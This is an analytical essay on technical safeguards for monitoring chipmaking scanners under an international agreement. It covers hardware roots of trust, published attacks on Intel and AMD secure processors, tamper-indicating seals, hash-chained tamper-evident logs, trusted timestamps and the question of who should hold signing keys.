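A signed copy of the scanner's signals is only as trustworthy as the device that signs it, and that device stays in the host's building all year. The inspector needs a secure chip to check remotely that the device is genuine and running the agreed software, and a tamper-indicating enclosure to see on visits whether anyone has opened it. In 2025 and 2026 researchers broke several of the best-known secure processors, mostly with cheap equipment, so a scanner safeguard would have to rely on the enclosure more than computer security normally does.

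### How a root of trust works

The root of trust is a small piece of hardware, often part of a larger chip. It contains a secret and a short program that nobody can change after manufacture.

When the module first starts, the chip draws random bits from electrical noise and makes a private and a public key from them. The private key never leaves the chip, which has a command for signing with it but none for reading it out. Whoever vouches for the module then signs the public key, producing a certificate that shows later readers the key belongs to a genuine module. Many commercial chips instead derive their keys from a secret that the vendor put there. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, a study of server processors, notes that the vendor then knows the key or the secret behind it. An inspector who distrusts the vendor should insist on a key that the chip generates for itself.

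Each time the module starts, the fixed program hashes the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after. This is measured start-up. The chip keeps the result in a register that software can extend but never set, because each new value is the hash of the old value together with the new measurement. For a module that loads a bootloader, a recorder program and a settings file, the register takes three values in turn:

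R1 = hash(0, bootloader)
R2 = hash(R1, recorder)
R3 = hash(R2, settings)

A change to any of the three files changes R3. A doctored bootloader could supply a false measurement of the recorder, but R3 would still be wrong because the fixed program hashes the bootloader before the bootloader runs. The host can't repair R3 afterwards, because it would have to find an input that hashes to the expected value.

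The inspector then sends a fresh random number, as in any attestation, and the module returns it in a signed answer that includes R3. The inspector checks the signature and the certificate, then compares R3 with the value the approved software should give.

The inspector can calculate that reference value from a copy of the software, but to know what the software does, the inspector also needs the source code and a way to compile it into exactly the same bytes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how Google publishes signed firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source, so a customer can confirm that the right file is running without knowing what is in it. The machines also accept configuration tables from their host, which can contain code, and Google publishes no signed reference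 values for them. A scanner's own settings could leave a similar gap. Because measurement happens at start-up, it would also miss an attacker who exploited a bug in the recorder while it was running.

AMD's server processors tie the chip's signing key to its firmware version, which would suit a scanner because scanners can stay in service for decades. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), the chip hashes a root secret up to 255 times and gives each version the value at its own point in the chain. Version 8 gets the secret after 247 rounds, and version 7 gets it after 248. One more hash turns version 8's value into version 7's, but nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief with version 7's key learns nothing about version 8's. If someone finds a flaw in version 7, the inspector can demand version 8. The scheme fails completely if the root secret leaks.

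### Where to put the module

Nobody appears to have published a price for a scanner module, so the costs below are rough.

| Placement | Cost | Who must consent | What the module can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in by the vendor | Mostly design and testing, spread over all new machines | The vendor, its government and the buyer | Potentially every internal signal, and the software on the scanner's own controllers |
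| Fitted at a service visit | The module, the engineers' time and lost production | The vendor, the host and any government that controls servicing | Internal signals that reach a connector the engineers can get at |
| Separate sealed box | A few hundred dollars of parts if it resembles EDAS, plus the enclosure and inspections | The host, and in practice the vendor if the tap could affect its warranty | Only the cables that both sides agree to tap |

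Cankaya suggests in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that monitoring equipment for AI data centres should cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Immersion scanners sell for tens of millions of dollars, so even 1 per cent would allow several hundred thousand dollars a machine, far more than the parts would cost. Downtime matters more to a chipmaker, because a scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour loses 6,600 wafer passes each day it is idle, equivalent to about 80 finished wafers if each needs 80 passes.

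A built-in module would have the best access to the scanner's data, since the vendor can place it beside the sensors. But it would come only with new machines, and one engineer estimates that China already has about 350 immersion scanners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar trade-off for AI chips. Features inside the chip offer the most transparency, but inspectors may not trust the supplier and may have to replace insecure chips. Separate devices can be added to existing hardware, and their designers can optimise them for security. For scanners, the distrusted supplier could be ASML, given how the June 2026 dispute went.

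Engineers could fit modules to installed machines during service visits, provided the vendor still services them. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act would end that servicing in China, so the US government might ask for modules while forbidding the visits needed to fit them. The host would probably object to letting foreign engineers put a sealed foreign device inside its most valuable machine. It could reasonably worry that the device might stop the scanner on command or leak process secrets.

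The separate box needs the least from the vendor. It also lets the inspector choose any chips, which matters because Cankaya treats any information-processing chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home. That rules out a single chip that both sides trust. Cankaya would instead have several simple processors from different supply chains compute the same hashes and compare them. A box with one processor from each side would let the host check that the inspector's device sends out only what they agreed, while the inspector relies on its own processor. However, the separate box has access to less information, and its cables are the easiest part of the arrangement to attack.

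For an agreement that had to start soon, the box beside the scanner looks like the realistic choice, and built-in modules could follow as factories buy new scanners. I would count on the service visit only where the vendor has a firm contract and its government approves.

### Tying the module to one scanner

Attestation shows that a genuine module is running the right software, but not where the module is or what it is connected to. A host could unplug the module and connect it to a computer that simulates a scanner working at a modest rate, while the real scanner runs unrecorded. Attestation doesn't establish what *Physical integrity* calls custody, meaning who controls the hardware and whether they protect it from tampering.

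Cloud customers face a similar trick, which Sakurai calls a relay attack. The attacker runs the customer's program on their own machine and presents credentials from a machine in a trusted data centre. In Sakurai's remedy, the data centre's owner signs a certificate for the unique identifier inside each processor it manages, and the customer checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. The check adds about 5 milliseconds, and the owner can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip's vendor. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement.

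Both schemes assume that the site's owner is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, which a host always has. The inspector would therefore have to watch the installation and then issue the certificate, and would need a physical way to keep the module and scanner together afterwards.

Timing the module's replies would not show that it had moved. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so moving the module 100 kilometres away adds about a millisecond to the round trip. Sakurai cites a measurement in which one common type of security chip took about 550 milliseconds to produce a signed report, and ordinary variation in that time could easily hide the extra millisecond.

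A fibre-optic seal could do better if the inspector threaded its loop through the module's case and a structural part of the scanner, so that nobody could separate them without opening or cutting the loop. The vendor could also put cryptographic keys in the scanner's controllers, so that the module records data only from controllers it can authenticate. That would defeat a simple dummy, but not a host that had extracted a controller's key.

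The inspector could also test the module's link to the scanner during a visit by choosing some fields and doses at random, watching the scanner expose a test wafer, and checking that the module recorded the same sequence. Without a visit, the host could expose the wafer on another scanner and feed matching signals to the module. But each scanner's lens and stages distort the pattern slightly in their own way, and chipmakers already measure these distortions to align one layer with the next, so an inspector might be able to recognise the machine from the wafer. Nobody appears to have tested whether a host could adjust a second scanner to imitate the first.

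A secure module attached to a declared scanner does not help if the host leaves that scanner idle and does the work on an undeclared one. Only a count of the machines on the factory floor, or evidence that the factory is producing more than its declared scanners could, would reveal this.

### Attacks on secure processors in 2025 and 2026

The attacks target confidential computing, in which a server's processor encrypts a customer's program and data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read them. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. All three use attestation to convince the customer that the protection is on.

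KU Leuven announced in 2025 that its researchers, working with the University of Birmingham, had defeated both companies' protections with a circuit board costing less than 50 euros. The attack, Battering RAM, needs brief access to the server's motherboard, and the researchers say it can be done without leaving a trace. They also say software can't easily fix the weakness because it is in the hardware.

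WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the attestation key. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers used second-hand electronics worth less than $1,000. *Physical integrity* reports that the attack takes under 45 minutes. With the key, the researchers could forge reports that passed Intel's standard checks, and they used one to join a blockchain's test network as a trusted member.

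In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines and signed reports for unprotected programs. They also passed off an Nvidia processor's attestation from a different computer as their own, which is the relay problem in practice.

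In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says it still does not undertake to prevent such physical attacks. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing chips, so they expect these attacks to remain viable for the foreseeable future.

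Shen and Qin then extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with the hash chain described above, using only software, without physical access. Anyone with that secret can calculate the key for every firmware version and so forge a valid report for any of them. The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 in the chip's permanent start-up program, which AMD cannot rewrite in chips already sold. AMD told the researchers it did not need to act because their method depended on the older vulnerability.

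These results come from servers, and a scanner module could avoid some of the problems. The memory attacks work on data travelling between the processor and separate memory chips. A module that only counts pulses and signs totals needs so little memory that it could do everything inside one chip. That is probably the most useful design lesson here, but a single chip can still be attacked. Shen and Qin cite work from 2021 in which attackers disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's built-in security processor and reached secrets it was supposed to keep on the chip.

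### Why a host with unlimited time is the hardest case

Intel and AMD can leave physical attacks out of their threat models because their main customers run servers in guarded buildings. *Physical integrity* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. In a chip factory under inspection, the host employs the guards, so they can't be relied on to stop the host from tampering with a security module.

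In *A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection*, a Sandia paper on nuclear safeguards from around 1980, Myre and Eaton assumed an adversary with considerable time, knowledge of the design and nearly unlimited resources. Cankaya adds that such an adversary can rehearse in secret on replicas and attack the real system only once a method works reliably. A host that can buy the module's chip on the open market can ruin a hundred of them in a laboratory without the inspector knowing. If the inspector were the only supplier of the chip and counted every one, the host would at least find it hard to get chips to practice on.

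A host that extracts a key can also go on signing false reports with it indefinitely. Designers usually limit the damage by giving each device its own key. But if an attack took 15 minutes, the figure *Physical integrity* gives for TEE.fail, a team could extract the keys from 350 modules in under 90 hours, so separate keys would delay a host by a couple of weeks.

The host is seriously constrained by its need to look honest. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography, meaning someone who will cheat only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught. To stay hidden, the host has to open every module without leaving a mark that an inspector notices. Practicing on copies can teach the host how to open a type of enclosure, but not how to recreate a random pattern that exists on only one real enclosure. Many nuclear seals depend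 on such patterns.

### Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures

Seals show whether somebody has gained access but provide no physical protection, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). A sealing system consists of a container, a means of attachment such as a wire, and the seal. An inspector has to examine all three, because an intruder could drill through the back of a box and leave the seal on its door intact.

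The agency's simplest seal is a metal cap that encloses the ends of a wire. Before use, staff record images of the random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap. An inspector later detaches the seal and takes it to headquarters, where staff compare it with the original images. The agency checks about 20,000 seals a year this way. The caps are cheap and sturdy, but comparing them takes a lot of work, and nobody learns that a seal is broken until it reaches headquarters. In 2011 the agency was still preparing a probe to detect whether someone had cut and rejoined the wire.

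Inspectors can check a COBRA seal on the spot. The seal uses a bundle of plastic fibres instead of a wire. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) explains that when an inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the rest makes a pattern, which the inspector photographs at installation and compares with the seal's pattern on later visits.

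The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) comes closest to what a scanner would need. It sends a pulse of light round a fibre loop about every 125 milliseconds and records the time and length of any opening. The fibre's core is so thin, at 9 thousandths of a millimetre, that the IAEA knew of no way to splice it between pulses. A foil of fine wires lines the housing to detect drilling. If anyone opens the electronics, the seal erases its keys, and an emergency battery with a life of about ten years keeps power available for this. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, which is enough for a scanner and a laser in another room.

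*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several materials that are hard to repair invisibly and could be used for the box around the module. Anodised aluminium shows bare metal where someone has cut it. Hematite particles set in plastic form a random arrangement that drilling disturbs, and glass or ceramic shatters. Other enclosures have optical fibres or conducting layers in their walls, so that a hole interrupts the light or the current. A light sensor inside a dark box can also detect an opening, but it has to keep a record that the intruder can't erase, since the box will be dark again once it is shut.

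Inspectors check many of these by eye, sometimes with a camera or ultraviolet lamp. On metal, they can also use an eddy-current probe to detect cutting or welding, which changes the metal's magnetic and electrical properties. The IAEA has used lasers to map the dents and pits on a container's surface and compare the result with an earlier map.

All of these methods have weaknesses. Smartt and Gastelum note that ordinary work scratches surfaces, that inspectors may not be able to see the back or underside of fixed equipment, and that electronic methods need power. They also warn that new technology has helped attackers and left the verification community at a disadvantage. Sandia's overview says the question "How do you verify a container you don't own?" still gets too little attention.

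The host owns the scanner, and engineers have to open its panels for maintenance, so sealing the whole machine would not work. The inspector could instead seal the module, the sensor it reads and the cable between them. EOSS keeps its batteries in an outer compartment so that staff can replace them without touching the protected electronics. A scanner module would similarly need any parts that wear out to be outside the protected section.

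The host could also attack without opening anything. Myre and Eaton point out that someone can expose a device to heat or radiation until it fails and then blame poor components. Their example, a two-camera surveillance system, had temperature and humidity labels and radiation detectors inside its housings to reveal such tampering. They considered the camera cables perhaps the most vulnerable part, so the electronics monitored them for breaks, short circuits and taps and recorded any warning in the video. They also recommended combining defences, such as putting a switch behind a protective surface to detect the surface's removal, so that an intruder has to damage the surface to reach the switch.

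An engineer who knocks the module during maintenance could also trigger key erasure, leaving the scanner without a valid recorder until an inspector arrived. At 275 wafers an hour, a week's wait would leave 46,200 passes unrecorded, enough for nearly 580 finished wafers. The host could blame an accident, perhaps truthfully. The inspector could seal a spare module and keep it on site, but someone trustworthy would still have to install it.

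Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a highly capable adversary, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the equipment. A chipmaker would resist cameras among its machines but might accept one that could see only the sealed box.

Inspectors could also take modules away, as they do with the metal cap. On each visit they would replace some at random and dismantle the old ones in their own laboratory to look for damage that a visual check would miss. If the host had tampered with 20 of 100 modules and the inspectors removed 10, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20, though they would still have to recognise the tampering.

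## Signed append-only logs and trusted time

Even if a sealed module signs every exposure, the host can withhold some of the signed entries from the inspector. The module therefore has to link its entries so that removing one leaves a break the inspector can detect. The inspector also needs to know when the module wrote each entry, or the host could submit last month's work as this month's. Cryptographers developed most of the methods between 1990 and 2009 for business documents and computer logs, but nobody appears to have tried them on a scanner.

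### Chaining the entries

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, started from the inventor's laboratory notebook, which has numbered pages in a sewn binding, with none left blank, so it is hard to add or remove a page without leaving traces. For digital documents, they put a hash from the previous certificate into each new one. A scanner module could similarly number its entries and compute each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so that every hash depends on all the entries before it.

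A toy hash that starts at 0 shows how this works. For each wafer, the new hash is 10 times the previous hash plus the wafer's number, reduced to its remainder after division by 97. Wafers 17, 18, 19 and 20 give the hashes 17, 91, 56 and 95, and the module signs each one. The inspector repeats the arithmetic on the records the host hands over and compares the results with the signed hashes.

| Log the host hands over | Wafers | Recomputed hashes | Result |
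|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 17, 18, 19, 20 | 17, 91, 56, 95 | All match |
| Wafer 18 edited to 28 | 17, 28, 19, 20 | 17, 4, 59, 28 | Mismatch from entry 2 |
| Wafer 18 deleted | 17, 19, 20 | 17, 92, 67 | Mismatch from entry 2 |
| Wafers 18 and 19 swapped | 17, 19, 18, 20 | 17, 92, 65, 88 | Mismatch from entry 2 |
| Last entry cut off | 17, 18, 19 | 17, 91, 56 | All match |

The host can't sign replacement hashes because the signing key is inside the module. An inspector can therefore detect edited, deleted or swapped entries, but not that the last entry is missing.

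To save work, the module could sign a checkpoint from time to time instead of signing every entry. Each checkpoint would give the number of entries so far and the latest hash. This would be unsafe with the toy hash, because a host that had changed wafer 18 to 28 could also change wafer 19 to 16, which would bring the third hash back to 56 and leave the fourth at 95. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, no known method could find such a compensating change in any useful time, so one signature on the latest hash protects everything before it.

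### Updating the key

A host that extracted the signing key could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) limits the damage by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key. After writing an entry, the logging machine hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds key 1,001 but can't run the hash backwards to recover key 1,000, so they can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper first drafted in 1998, studied this property, called forward security, and also applied it to logs on computers that intruders might break into.

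Schneier and Kelsey stated that nothing protects the entries a machine writes after an attacker takes it over. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes Kelsey's caveat that these logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." An intruder who gets in earlier can also forge more of the log, because every later key follows from the stolen one. Key updating would therefore help most with a scanner whose host kept accurate records for several years before it began falsifying them.

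The original scheme has another drawback for an agreement between states. As with TLS, the two machines share a secret, so a host could accuse the inspector of inventing the evidence. According to Kelsey, Jason Holt later extended the idea to digital signatures, which remove this problem. For example, the module could make a new key pair each day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key.

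Checking can also be slow, because the verifier has to derive every earlier key in turn to check one entry (*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, 2026). For a scanner this looks manageable. Deriving even 175 million keys, one for each field that a busy scanner exposes in a year, would take an ordinary computer a few minutes at most, and changing the key once an hour would cut the number to 8,760 a year.

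Careless checking is a more serious danger. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues) examines the logging software in almost all modern versions of Linux. Since 2012 it had offered a feature that seals log entries with a new key for each period, often 15 minutes, and then destroys the key. The cryptography was sound, but the program that verified the seals did not check that an entry's date fell within the period of the key that sealed it. An intruder with today's key could therefore seal an entry dated last month, and it would pass verification.

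They also found that an intruder could cut entries out and resume sealing, because the program did not check for gaps between periods. Version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes the logger, fixed both problems. SUSE, a Linux distributor, rates the truncation flaw as low in severity and notes that the developers reportedly denied it was a vulnerability. For over a decade, a widely available log-sealing feature failed to do its main job. An inspectorate would need to have outsiders attack its checking software as thoroughly as they attack the module.

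### Cutting off the end

The flaw in Linux resembles the case in the last row of the table. A chain shows that each entry follows from the ones before it, but it can't show that no entries came after the last one. A host could hide Friday's production by handing over a log that ends on Thursday night, with every hash and signature intact.

A more recent logging system, KennyLoggings, had a version of this problem too. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how it stored a short authentication code in readable form beside each entry, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and put an old code back as the current one. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the stored codes, which stops an intruder who arrives after the event from reusing them. It would not stop a host that keeps a complete old copy of the log and its codes and presents that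 copy.

The remedy is to put evidence of the log's length beyond the host's control. Every minute, the module would send the inspector a signed heartbeat with the number of log entries, the latest hash and the heartbeat's own sequence number. It would do this even when the scanner was idle, so a night without exposures would still leave about 500 signed messages. In the toy example, an inspector with a heartbeat that recorded four entries and a latest hash of 95 would immediately notice that wafer 20 was missing.

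A host could then remove only the entries written since the last heartbeat the inspector received. At 275 wafers an hour, those entries would cover about five wafers if the scanner sent a heartbeat every minute, and 6,600 if it sent one a day. If each heartbeat took about 100 bytes, sending one every minute would add up to about 50 megabytes a year.

Schneier and Kelsey say designers can set the interval according to how often they expect attackers to compromise a machine. For a scanner, it should also depend on how quickly someone could break in. The TEE.fail attack on server processors took about 15 minutes. A module that checked its enclosure continuously would probably get a warning out before the host reached the key, but one that reported once a day would not.

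Even if the module stores its entries to send later, a dishonest host could still cut the network cable on Friday evening, run the scanner all weekend, and report on Monday that a power surge had destroyed the module. At full speed, that would hide 13,200 passes, or 165 finished wafers at 80 passes each. An agreement could treat any hours when the module sends nothing as full production unless the stored entries are recovered, as it could for hours when the host bypasses a signal tap.

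Cankaya, writing about monitors in AI data centres, argues that an inspector would notice missing hashes if a cheat silenced a monitor, so the cheat would also have to make it produce plausible ones. This deters a host only if recorders rarely drop entries by themselves, since the host could otherwise blame the recorder for entries the host had removed. In tests under heavy load, Zhao and colleagues found that Nitro lost almost no entries, while other logging systems lost between 31 and 98 per cent. Those tests were on servers recording every action of busy programs. A scanner that exposes 5,000 wafers a day would write fewer than six field entries a second, though a module that logged every laser pulse, at 4,000 or more a second, could lose entries.

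A chipmaker might refuse to connect a scanner to any outside network. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also works with couriers, or with someone reading about 22 digits over the telephone, 20 of which come from a hash. A fab could similarly read out the latest hash to an inspector each evening. The inspector should ask for all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash, because it is now easy to find two different logs that share a 20-digit code. A daily call would be much cheaper than a secure link, but the host could remove records of up to a day's production before each call.

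### Proving one entry among 175 million

As a hash chain grows, proving that an early entry belongs to it takes more data, because the host has to supply a hash for every later entry. Suppose a scanner makes 5,000 wafer passes a day and exposes 96 fields on each. That gives 480,000 entries a day and about 175 million a year. At 32 bytes a hash, the proof for an entry from the middle of the year would take about 2.8 gigabytes by the end of the year.

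*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a tree instead. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the basic form with four records whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F gives G, and hashing C and G gives H, the single hash at the top. To prove that the third record is in the log, the host shows the record and the hashes F and C. The inspector hashes the record to get D, hashes D with F to get G, hashes C with G, and checks that the result is H. A false record would not produce H.

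Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A year of the scanner's log has between about 134 million (2^27) and 268 million (2^28) entries, so the proof needs 28 hashes, or just under 900 bytes. For a real log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof where a chain might have needed 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, about 300 times as many as the scanner would produce.

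Small proofs would let an inspector sample the log without seeing the rest of the host's data. The host would first commit to the year's log by handing over the top hash. The inspector would then pick 500 entries at random, and the host would reveal those entries with their proofs. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, the sample would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise a false entry, for example by comparing it with the etching tool's record of the same wafer. Sampling would not find missing entries, so the inspector would also need the entry count and the heartbeats.

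The host can also use the tree to prove that today's log extends yesterday's. It supplies a few hashes from which the inspector can rebuild both top hashes, which works only if the older entries are the same in both logs. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If a host knows that nobody will audit a checkpoint, it can falsify the entries beneath it without risk.

Schneier and Kelsey assume a machine that can be trusted until somebody breaks into it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the start. A scanner safeguard has to handle both cases, because the sealed module can be trusted until the host opens it, but the host's storage, which holds the millions of entries, can never be trusted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, gives a commercial example of the problem of trusting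 the log keeper. Amazon's CloudTrail protects customers' logs with hashes, but this relies on Amazon to operate it honestly, so it doesn't help somebody who is in a dispute with Amazon.

### Fixing the time

Timestamps matter because most limits apply to a period. If an annual limit took effect on 1 January, a host that could backdate 10,000 passes into December would get 125 finished wafers beyond the limit. False timestamps would also hide a mismatch between the exposure log and evidence from outside the scanner.

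Ordinary drift in the module's own clock isn't a great worry, because a clock accurate to five parts per million, like the one in the newer EDAS box, would be wrong by less than three minutes after a year. But the host controls the module's temperature and power supply, and the early EDAS box lost the time whenever the power failed. After restarting, a module would need to log the restart and get the correct time from another source.

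Satellite navigation signals carry very accurate time, but they are too weak to reach a scanner deep inside a factory, so the receiver would need a roof antenna and a cable through the host's building. Ordinary civilian GPS signals have no digital signature, so the host could unplug the antenna and connect a simulator set to any date. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast data that lets a receiver check that a navigation message is genuine. Even then, the host could record the genuine signal and replay it later, which would put the module's time behind the true time but never ahead of it. The module should reject any satellite time that differs from its own clock by more than the clock's normal error. The host would then gain very little from spoofing unless it first made the clock fail.

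A time-stamping service can supply signed time instead. The module sends it the latest hash, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service receives only the hash, so the exposure data stays hidden from it. The stamp proves that the log existed by that time, but the log could be older, and the service might help the host cheat.

Haber and Stornetta guarded against a dishonest time-stamping service by chaining the stamps of all its customers together. The service couldn't postdate a document, because the stamp would have to contain parts of requests that hadn't arrived yet. It couldn't backdate one either, because it had already issued the next stamps in the chain to other people. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only remaining fraud was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. That would be very difficult if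 the service had customers in many countries, some of them hostile to the host country.

They also proposed a scheme without a central service. The document's hash would select a set of people from a directory, and each would sign the document with the time. To get a false timestamp, a forger would need a document whose hash selected only accomplices. If half the people in the directory were corrupt and the hash selected 40, the forger would have to try about a trillion documents. The scheme would suit a large public network better than an agreement with five or six members.

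An inspector can also establish when entries were written without trusting anyone else's clock. At 9:00 the inspector sends the module a random number, which the module writes into the chain as an ordinary entry. At 9:10 the inspector receives a checkpoint that covers it. Every entry between the random number and the checkpoint must have been written in those ten minutes, because nobody could have known the number before 9:00 and the checkpoint had arrived by 9:10. The host could delay the messages, but this would only widen the interval.

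Haber and Stornetta noted that time-stamping normally shows only that a document is not backdated, since its author may have written it long before. If the stamping is part of creating the document, it also limits how early the document could have been created. They gave the example of a telephone switch that passes linking information from one call to the next. The same applies to a scanner if the module writes each entry as the exposure happens.

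These challenges expose a replayed old log, because it would contain the random numbers from its own period. They also expose a log prepared in advance. Suppose a host spends Monday feeding the module invented signals of an idle scanner, intending to submit the result as Tuesday's log while the real scanner runs unrecorded. That log would lack the number that the inspector chooses on Tuesday. The host would instead have to feed in the false signals live, all day on Tuesday, at the speed of a real scanner. That is harder but possible, and a challenge would not expose it, just as it would not have exposed Stuxnet.

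Cankaya would leave the time out of the monitors' messages and have each side record when the messages arrive. Timestamps worry the host because a hostile device could hide stolen data in their last few digits, because nobody could tell what the correct digits were. A scanner module could likewise send only counts and hashes, and keep its detailed times in the log inside the factory, where the host could examine them before disclosing anything.

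### Different logs for different inspectors

A host that had extracted the module's key could keep two logs. If one inspector checked production against a limit and another compared exposures with the factory's electricity use, the host could show the first a log with 3,000 passes a day and the second a log with 5,000. Each log would have a sound chain, valid signatures, regular heartbeats and the random numbers its own inspector sent, so neither inspector could find anything wrong alone.

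If they exchange checkpoints, they will find two signed with the same key that have the same entry number but different hashes. An honest module would never produce such a pair. A third party can check the two signatures, and the host can't explain them as a network fault. If the checkpoints have different entry numbers, the host still can't supply a proof that one log extends the other.

Crosby and Wallach suggest that the parties share checkpoints with each other or that the logger publish them where everyone will see the same one. Not every auditor has to examine every checkpoint, as long as at least one honest auditor examines each. Exchanging checkpoints takes almost no effort, but it has to happen outside the host's network. In an agreement between several states, the simplest arrangement might be for each state to publish the checkpoints it receives.

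Schneier and Kelsey's cross-linking would go further by having pairs of logging machines exchange their latest hashes and record each other's in their own logs. If the twenty scanners in a factory did this every hour, rewriting one scanner's log would mean rewriting all twenty. However, the host owns all of them, so linking them with scanners in other countries would be better. A Chinese fab's hashes could go into the logs of machines in the Netherlands or Taiwan, which the Chinese government could not easily reach.

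### Publishing hashes early

A fab could start protecting its records now, even if nobody inspects it. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* makes this argument about the identifiers that TSMC burns into its chips. TSMC would arrange its list of identifiers in a hash tree and publish only the top hash whenever it added a batch, without revealing the size of the batch. Nobody could then change the list unnoticed, even with access to the company's database. Cankaya considers such access a real risk, since Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets.

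Cankaya argues for acting soon mainly because a hash published today predates any particular dispute. Once an agreement is under negotiation, both sides will suspect that a company has been pressured to change its past records.

The same method would suit exposure records. A chipmaker could publish one hash a day for each scanner and keep the logs private. If an agreement followed in 2030, inspectors could ask for the logs from 2027 and check them against the old hashes. They would also learn what the factory's normal records looked like, which would help them recognise forgeries later. Vendors could do this as well. ASML could publish hashes of the data it collects from its machines, and later show that it had not adjusted that data to suit the US government or its customers.

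A published hash would prove only that the records had not changed since it was published. Its value depends on the owner having had no motive to falsify the records before then, and Chinese fabs may already have one, given American export controls and the accusations of June 2026. The owner could also refuse to disclose the records later, though the refusal would be public.

A company could publish hashes of several logs for the same day and later reveal the most convenient one, so everyone would have to agree beforehand on one hash per scanner per day, published in a fixed place. Entries would also need a random number mixed in before hashing. Wafer and reticle numbers follow regular patterns, so a competitor who obtained the hash of a single entry could otherwise try all the likely values until one matched. The company would have to keep the exact original files, because converting them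 to a new database format would change every hash. Records meant to last for decades may outlive the algorithms that protect them. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) proves that one design for audit records would resist an attacker with a quantum computer, but the proofs assume that the hash function and signatures can resist such an attacker.

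## Who should hold the signing keys

A secure module can generate its own private key and never release it, so nobody has to hold that key. But whoever certifies the module can still forge its records. Suppose the vendor certifies the modules on a factory's 20 scanners. It could make another key pair on an office computer, certify that pair as belonging to scanner 14, and sign a year of invented exposures with it. An inspector who checked the signatures and the certificate would find nothing wrong. Whoever approves the module's software could also falsify records, by approving a version that miscounts the passes before the module signs the total.

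If the parties published every certificate in an append-only log, anyone could see that scanner 14 had two. The log would not expose a certifier that supplied the module with a key already inside and kept a copy of that key.

### Five possible holders

| Holder | What it could forge | What others could press it to do | What the other parties would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Any record, such as a low count for a busy scanner | The state can order its own factory to sign anything | Hidden production |
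| Vendor | Records for every scanner it certifies | Its government could demand false records or a shutdown, and a big customer could ask for lenient ones | The host would fear sabotage and spying, and the inspector would fear that the vendor is protecting its sales |
| Vendor's home government | The same records, if it can compel the vendor | Allies could ask it to incriminate the host | Evidence made to justify export controls |
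| Inspector | Records showing that the host broke a limit | Its political leaders may want a violation found, or may want none | False accusations |
| International body | Records for every module it certifies | The states that fund and staff it could lean on its officials | Staff from rival states, and slow decisions |

A key held by the host is still of some use, because the host can't easily deny a figure it signed, though it could claim that an official defected with the key. If the inspector holds the key instead, the inspector can trust the records because it knows whether it has forged anything, but a neutral government can't tell a genuine violation from one the inspector invented.

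The vendor is an attractive choice because it knows the scanner best, but it may also have too much power over it. In 2024 the Taipei Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML can remotely shut down its EUV scanners, and that it had reassured Dutch officials of this when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The sources described the shut-off as part of regular servicing and updates, and said the machines soon stop anyway without ASML's spare parts. ASML declined to comment. It says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data.

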